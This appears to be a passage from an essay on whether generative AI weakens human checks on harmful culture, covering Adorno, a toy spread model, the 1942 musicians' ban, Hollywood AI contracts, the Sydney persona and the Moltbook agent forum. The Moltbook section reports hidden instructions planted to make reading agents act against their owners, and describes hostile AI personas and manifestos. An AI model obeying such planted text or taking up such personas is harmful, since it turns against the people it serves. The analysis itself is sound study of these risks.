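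The experiments also suggest that pseudo-individualisation, the disguising of sameness as individuality, can arise without anyone planning it. Adorno thought the culture industry had to work at it. Doshi and Hauser's raters found the AI-assisted stories more novel, although the stories were more alike as a group. A reader who sees only a few works at a time has no way to notice the similarity.

Adorno and Horkheimer would probably still have blamed the narrowing on the company behind the technology, and the comparison of base models with feedback-trained ones gives that view some support. The agencies Adorno described had to reject unconventional songs one at a time, whereas a company that tunes a model towards what its raters approve of changes the first suggestion every user receives.

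## Which checks on harmful culture depend on human makers, and which on human audiences?

Kulveit and colleagues fear a culture that harms the people who live in it and that those people can no longer correct. That is worse than greater uniformity, which can be harmless. They argue that several checks have limited such harm in the past and that AI could weaken all of them. Some of these checks depend on people making culture, while others depend only on people receiving it and passing it on. How much of the danger comes from generative AI alone depends on which checks belong to each group.

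### Three limits on harmful culture

Kulveit and colleagues start with individuals. A recipe, a slogan or a religion usually spreads only if it appeals to people, whether because it is useful, stirs their emotions or exploits a common bias. A conspiracy theory can easily meet this condition, so the condition excludes little except ideas that nobody wants.

The next check works on communities. A practice that badly weakens its followers tends to disappear because their community loses out to others. Kulveit and colleagues take this idea from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who applied evolutionary thinking to culture in the 1980s. This idea is the basis of host dependence, the claim that culture which destroys its human carriers limits its own spread. The limit is loose. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that ideologies have driven people to murder, suicide and genocide, and those ideologies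 had many living supporters at the time.

People also steer culture on purpose by choosing what to teach, moderating forums, publishing criticism and promoting values they believe in. Makers do this when they decide what to make, and especially when they refuse to make something.

Of these limits, host dependence is the one on which Kulveit and colleagues rest their warning about ideologies carried by AI systems.

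### If machines make everything and people receive it

If machines produced every song, film, sermon and political speech but the audience were still entirely human, works would need some appeal, because people could ignore what they disliked. Machines might find appealing works faster than human makers do, including works that appeal to people's weaknesses.

Host dependence would also survive, though a small model shows a weak point in it. Let C be the number of people who hold a harmful belief. Each year, the average holder wins over b new people, a share d of holders lose interest, and a share h die or become too badly off to pass the belief on. The number of holders then changes each year by

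(b − d − h) · C.

With b = 0.3, d = 0.2 and h = 0.3, it falls by 20% a year and the belief dies out. A milder version, with h below 0.1, would spread. Now suppose that machine-made works win over another m people a year, whether or not any holder helps. The yearly change becomes

(b − d − h) · C + m,

and the number of holders settles at m / (d + h − b). If m is 1,000, that is 5,000 people, of whom 1,500 die or come to ruin every year.

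Machine production could therefore sustain a belief that would otherwise disappear, but harm would still limit its reach. If h were 0.6, the number of holders would settle at only 2,000, and every recruit would have to be a living person whom the belief had not yet ruined. A ministry with paid writers could also sustain a belief this way, by broadcasting a message that few listeners repeat. Machines would make the campaign cheaper and let its owner run it without employing any believers.

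The check might also come too late. A community can take generations to fail, while machines might refine a harmful idea in weeks. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would have less time to develop cultural "antibodies", the awareness that societies slowly build up of dangers such as spam and online radicalisation. The check also needs communities that do not share the harmful practice and can outcompete those that do, so it would work badly if a few platforms supplied everyone with the same culture. Worldwide curation of human work could cause that problem too.

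Deliberate steering would lose more, because satire, criticism and textbooks are themselves works that machines would make. People could steer culture only by choosing, moderating, making laws and talking to one another, not by making something better or refusing to make something bad.

### If machines also receive it and pass it on

If AI systems take up a belief from one another, the number of AI systems that carry it, M, changes by (b′ − d′) · M, where b′ and d′ are the rates at which they pick the belief up and lose it. The harm to people, h, no longer appears, so a belief could ruin everyone who encountered it and still spread. The most extreme outcome requires this kind of spread, which machine production alone cannot bring about.

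Even then, the machines would still depend on people, because AI systems need hardware and electricity that somebody has to pay for. A belief that ruined enough customers and investors would eventually stop the machines as well. Kulveit and colleagues think the economy might also stop depending on people, so their worst cultural outcome requires their worst economic one.

| Check | Machines make, people receive | Machines also receive and pass on |
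|---|---|---|
| A variant must appeal to individuals | Remains, though machines may exploit weaknesses better | Applies to whatever AI systems take up |
| Ruined communities stop carrying it | Largely remains, but machine supply can replace lost carriers | Fails, unless the harm reaches those who pay for the machines |
| People steer culture deliberately | Remains for audiences, teachers and lawmakers, but makers can no longer refuse | Remains mainly for those who control the machines |

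Makers' power to refuse is the only item in the middle column that machine production removes completely. How much losing it matters depends on what makers have achieved by refusing.

### The musicians who stopped recording

The recording ban that kept Les Brown's band from making records until November 1944 is one of the strongest examples of makers refusing to work. James Petrillo, the president of the American Federation of Musicians, complained that the musician was the only worker who made the machine that replaced him, unlike the coachman, who had not built the automobile. Radio stations and jukeboxes played records without paying the performers anything more. *The Silence Was Deafening* (Mars, 2016) recounts that Petrillo first tried milder remedies, such as urging disc jockeys to destroy each record after one play. A court ruling in 1940 left stations free to broadcast any record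 they had bought, so he turned to the record companies.

The union kept the ban in place despite opposition from the public and the government. In a 1942 Gallup poll, over 70% of the public wanted the ban to end. The Justice Department sued, but the courts dismissed the case because it concerned a labour dispute. In October 1944 President Roosevelt asked Petrillo to send the musicians back, but Petrillo declined. The ban could last that long because nearly every important player belonged to the union. *1942-1944* (2007), an account on an activist history site, names the Boston Symphony as the only significant exception.

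Decca, a smaller label, had too few stockpiled recordings to outlast the dispute, so it agreed to pay a royalty while a federal board was still hearing the case. Mars reports that RCA and Columbia followed because they were losing customers to the companies that had signed.

The royalty went into a union fund that paid musicians to give free concerts in parks, schools and hospitals. Museum of Broadcast Communications' *American Federation of Musicians* puts the royalty at 1.5 to 2 cents a record, while Motion Picture Herald reported in 1944 that the fees started at a quarter of a cent. According to Mars, a union lawyer, the fund collected about $4.5 million and paid 45,000 musicians, or roughly $100 each. But Local 802 AFM's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016) says most of the money went to part-timers who earned their living in other ways. Congress outlawed the arrangement in 1947, and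 the union needed a second ban in 1948 to win a replacement fund, which still exists.

The ban also hurt the bands it was meant to help. The companies recorded singers instead, and Mars thinks those records helped Frank Sinatra and others replace the big bands in public favour. So even in 1942 the companies had a partial substitute for the musicians who refused to record, and a music generator would have been a much better one.

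### Hollywood in 2023 and 2026

American screenwriters struck from May to September 2023, and actors from July to November. The writers wanted better pay and limits on AI. They feared that studios would generate first drafts by machine and hire writers only to revise them, which pays much less. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) quotes Mike Schur, a television writer on the bargaining committee, who thought the studios might announce before the next talks, in 2026, that they no longer needed writers.

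The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won rules that deal with this fear directly. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that, under the contract, AI does not count as a writer and its output does not count as literary material. A studio that gives someone a machine-written screenplay must therefore pay and credit that person as the screenplay's first writer. The studio must also disclose any AI material it supplies. It cannot require writers to use AI, but they may use it if the studio agrees.

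These AI rules stop studios from using AI to cut the pay of writers they hire, but they do not require studios to hire any. The contract also did not forbid studios from training AI on scripts they already owned (Fortune, 2023), though the union reserved the right to argue that such training was unlawful.

Schur's fear that the studios would say they could manage without writers had not come true by 2026. That year the studios reached a deal with the writers' union about three weeks after talks began, and it included $280 million in new contributions to the writers' health fund. But the new AI terms were modest. According to WGA (2026), a studio must tell the union in writing if it licenses scripts to train a commercial generative system, and the union may then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers. The studio could presumably refuse to pay.

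The actors' new contract goes further in its wording. Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026) quotes a principle "strongly favoring human performances". The contract also covers synthetic performers, which generative AI invents without copying a particular actor. Producers state that they do not intend to use one in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value". This is weaker than a ban because it only states an intention and allows an exception, and a producer might well count lower costs as value. The actors' union won a firmer rule for television animation in 2025. SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin* (2025) says a producer who creates any synthetic voice must notify the union and bargain over payment.

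It is hard to tell whether the unions settled for modest AI terms because they lacked leverage or because they had other priorities. More than 90% of voters in each union approved the contracts, although *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that only about 19% of eligible actors voted. A member of the writers' negotiating committee told the Los Angeles Times that members' first reaction was relief at avoiding a strike while the industry was shrinking. People who are short of work cannot easily threaten to strike, whether or not AI caused the shortage.

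Both contracts run until 2030, so the unions probably won't have another good chance to strike over AI until then. The contracts also bind only the studios that signed them, so they don't protect against someone who makes a series with a video generator and posts it online.

### How much refusal protects

Most makers never had this power. The composers who wrote filler music for Spotify under pseudonyms had no union contract to keep others from replacing them, and the illustrators on Pixiv could only post less. Even the successful refusals were mainly about money. The musicians who refused to make commercial records in 1942 did not object to the songs.

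They also kept working for the government. When the head of the wartime information office urged Petrillo to withdraw the ban as a patriotic duty, he replied that the union would still make recordings for the armed services, according to a report by the broadcasters' trade association, NAB (1943). The union later made special discs for troops. Those discs were harmless, but they show that the ban was never aimed at the state. States with worse purposes have also found willing artists, such as Leni Riefenstahl, who filmed the 1934 Nazi rally.

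Refusal works only if almost everyone who could do the job refuses. A record company in 1942 needed whole orchestras, and nearly all the players belonged to the union. A propaganda ministry may need only a few writers. If a country has 10,000 writers and one in a thousand is willing to work for the ministry, it has ten, which is probably enough for its slogans and speeches. Machine production removes little protection in this case because refusal offered little. It removes more where a work needs many skilled people, as a feature film still does.

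Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian states need human agents for their security services. Refusals by soldiers and police have probably limited such states more than refusals by songwriters. This fits Adorno's view that artists' quarrels with managers seldom changed the product. When makers of culture have refused, they have mostly protected their own income and some of their independence. If they lost the power to refuse, people would have less influence over culture, but the main barrier to a culture that destroys its audience would remain.

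### Sydney and who carried it

The claim that machines already pass on culture without people rests heavily on "Sydney", a hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 and that later models can reproduce. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes it as a strain that spread "not by humans but by the AI training loop itself".

However, people did the posting and reporting and typed the prompts that later brought the Sydney persona back. The model stored the pattern and produced it on request. Unlike a library, it could also continue the character in new conversations, but no model passed the persona to another without human involvement.

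The evidence that the persona moved between companies is also thin. Kulveit and colleagues name Llama 3.1, a Meta model, and credit an online commentator called xlr8harder. Sahoo instead credits a 2023 essay by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, but the essay's title mentions only Bing's chatbot. Neither paper compares models trained with and without texts about Sydney. Such a comparison would show whether those texts taught later models the persona, or whether any capable model can play a jealous, unstable chatbot because such characters are common in fiction.

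Kulveit and colleagues report that commercial developers now usually modify their models to prevent the Sydney persona from emerging, presumably because customers would dislike it. This suggests that as long as people are the audience, culture that models reproduce easily can still fail to spread because it repels people.

### A forum for agents

Moltbook looked like much stronger evidence. It opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion site where only AI agents (programs that use a language model to act on a person's behalf) could post. Within days, agents were discussing their own consciousness, publishing manifestos against humanity and founding a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Elon Musk called the site an early stage of the singularity, a hypothetical period of runaway machine progress.

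Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate what the agents did by themselves from what their owners prompted. Most ran on software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read and post. When a person tells an agent to post right away, the gaps between its posts become less regular. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of each account's gaps by their average. An agent that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting.

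Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between. None of the six themes that made Moltbook famous clearly began with an autonomous account. Three, including consciousness and Crustafarianism, began with accounts that posted irregularly. Agents wrote about "my human" because the site's instructions suggested it as a topic. Security researchers had also found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the claimed 1.5 million agents, and that anyone could post under any agent's name.

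One weakness of Li's method is that it measures only when an account posted. A person could write every word and schedule the posts regularly, and an independent agent could look irregular because its owner switches off the laptop at night. Li uses a 44-hour shutdown of the site to confirm the method. In the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which Li attributes to scheduled agents having to wait for their owners to reconnect them. But Li attributes a rise in regular posting over the first three days to scheduled agents not needing to be reconnected. These explanations contradict each other, so the 15.3% is a rough estimate.

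*When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that define an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so even an agent that posts on a schedule follows instructions a person wrote. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that changes to the agents' instructions could alter their behaviour overnight, while a flattering tone and uniform vocabulary persisted and probably came from the underlying models. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes a site with no human users in the loop. That description fits the site's formal rules but is misleading about who decided what the agents said.

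The agents were also a poor audience for one another. Li found that 93.8% of comments were direct replies to a post, with no further conversation. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in human social networks. *Form Without Function* adds that information seldom travelled beyond the site. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia et al., 2026) found that activity and popularity on Moltbook followed many of the same statistical patterns as in human communities. But accounts can produce such patterns without passing on any ideas that matter to them. People spread the famous posts, mainly as screenshots.

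Some text on Moltbook was clearly aimed at machines. Researchers whom Li cites found hidden instructions in 2.6% of the site's content, intended to make any agent that read them act against its owner's wishes. Such text doesn't need to appeal to people and can harm the owner of an agent that reads it, so neither of the first two checks applies in the usual way. People were apparently behind these attacks, so the attacks are nearly the reverse of the Korean ballad, which a machine largely made for a human audience.

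Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. In The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions*, a Meta executive praises Moltbook's registry, in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". Under that plan, at least, an agent still represents its human owner.

### Machines that read for people

A more ordinary machine audience is software that reads something so that a person does not have to. Kulveit and colleagues compare the AI intermediaries they expect to the lawyers people need to deal with the courts, and suggest that opting out could become impossible. This is a forecast, and they give no figures on how many people already have software read for them.

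A person who reads an AI summary of an article is still an audience, and the summary must suit that reader, so the first two checks still apply to it. But the article must now suit the software, and its writer has lost direct contact with the public. If an agent instead reads fifty reviews and orders a vacuum cleaner without any person reading them, the reviews have to persuade only the agent, and the owner can judge them only by whether the vacuum cleaner works. A political essay has no such test. If agents read it, discussed it and advised their owners how to vote, the owners might never learn which argument had persuaded them.

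Makers can occasionally refuse a machine audience too. The WGA advises writers to refuse if a company wants to use AI to transcribe a pitch meeting. The reason is again pay, since the transcript would give the company written material for free.

### Measuring human influence

Sahoo proposes a framework that covers both sides of the question by distinguishing three ways AI can displace people. In production displacement, machine-made works take attention and income from human makers. In selection displacement, software selects which works people come across. In participation displacement, AI companions, tutors and therapists replace the people with whom humans form and contest their values. Sahoo calls the last the most profound.

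The small model above somewhat supports that ranking. If people talk mostly to AI systems, they pass fewer beliefs to one another (b falls) and get more of their beliefs from machines (m rises). The spread of a belief would then depend less on the people who already hold it and more on whoever runs the machines. Host dependence would still set a limit, because people would have to carry the belief.

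Sahoo also argues that cultural disempowerment is hard to notice because culture shapes the preferences people use to judge culture. Kulveit and colleagues similarly observe that the modern Western love of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. The argument has some force over generations, but it is hard to test because a lack of complaints would count as evidence for it. And people are complaining loudly now. Writers and actors have struck over AI, and most listeners in Deezer's survey want labels on AI music.

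To detect the change, Sahoo proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index, a weighted average of four numbers between 0 and 1:

- Production = 1 − Σ α·A, where A is the AI-made share of people's attention in each field, such as music or film, and α is the weight of that field.
- Selection = Σ r·H / Σ r, where H is the share of decisions in each channel that a person with real power to override the software oversees, and r is the channel's reach.
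- Participation = time people spend socially with people, divided by time they spend socially with people and AI together.
- Diversity = the variety of AI-made culture divided by the variety of human culture, with a maximum of 1.

Nobody has calculated the index for any country, but parts of it could be estimated. On Deezer, fully AI-generated tracks receive 1–3% of plays, which gives a production score for music of 0.97 to 0.99. Excluding fraudulent plays by bots, which involve no human attention, raises the score above 0.995. Other services have similar data and could publish them. The notices required by Hollywood's new contracts could show how often studios license scripts for training, if the unions published the count. Measuring participation would require surveys and logs from people's devices, which Sahoo recognises as a privacy problem.

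Changing the weights can reverse which society scores higher. In one hypothetical society, machines make everything, but people choose what to watch and talk only to one another. In another, people make everything, but software does all the choosing and people spend three quarters of their social time with AI. If diversity scores 1 in both, equal weights give the first society 0.75 and the second 0.56. If production gets 70% of the weight and the others 10% each, the first scores 0.30 and the second 0.83.

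Sahoo wants citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot with guaranteed places for minority cultures, to set the weights. The assemblies would also issue binding instructions that regulators turn into standards for AI systems, and an international body would coordinate them. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people cannot recognise their own capture, because captured people would choose badly. Sahoo answers that the assemblies should review each new type of AI product before its release, but that would help only if they began work before the capture started. Sahoo also accepts that a community might freely choose more AI than the index favours.

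The diversity score has a further flaw, which Sahoo partly acknowledges. In the earlier example of ten musical styles, the AI-made supply would score 0.73 against an evenly balanced human one. If human musicians then copied the AI's preferences, the score would return to 1 even though variety had fallen, because the human supply used for comparison would have changed.

None of the four numbers counts AI systems that receive culture from other AI systems. This is the largest gap, because a culture would need such an audience to survive the ruin of its human one. Researchers could measure how much of what agents read never leads to a result that a person sees. They could also run a forum like Moltbook, stop all human prompting, and see whether a belief still spread among the agents after a month. The shutdown in February resembled this test, and the share of posts attacking humanity fell from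 0.43% before it to 0.06% afterwards. But the shutdown cut off the agents as well as their owners, and the joke may have worn off.
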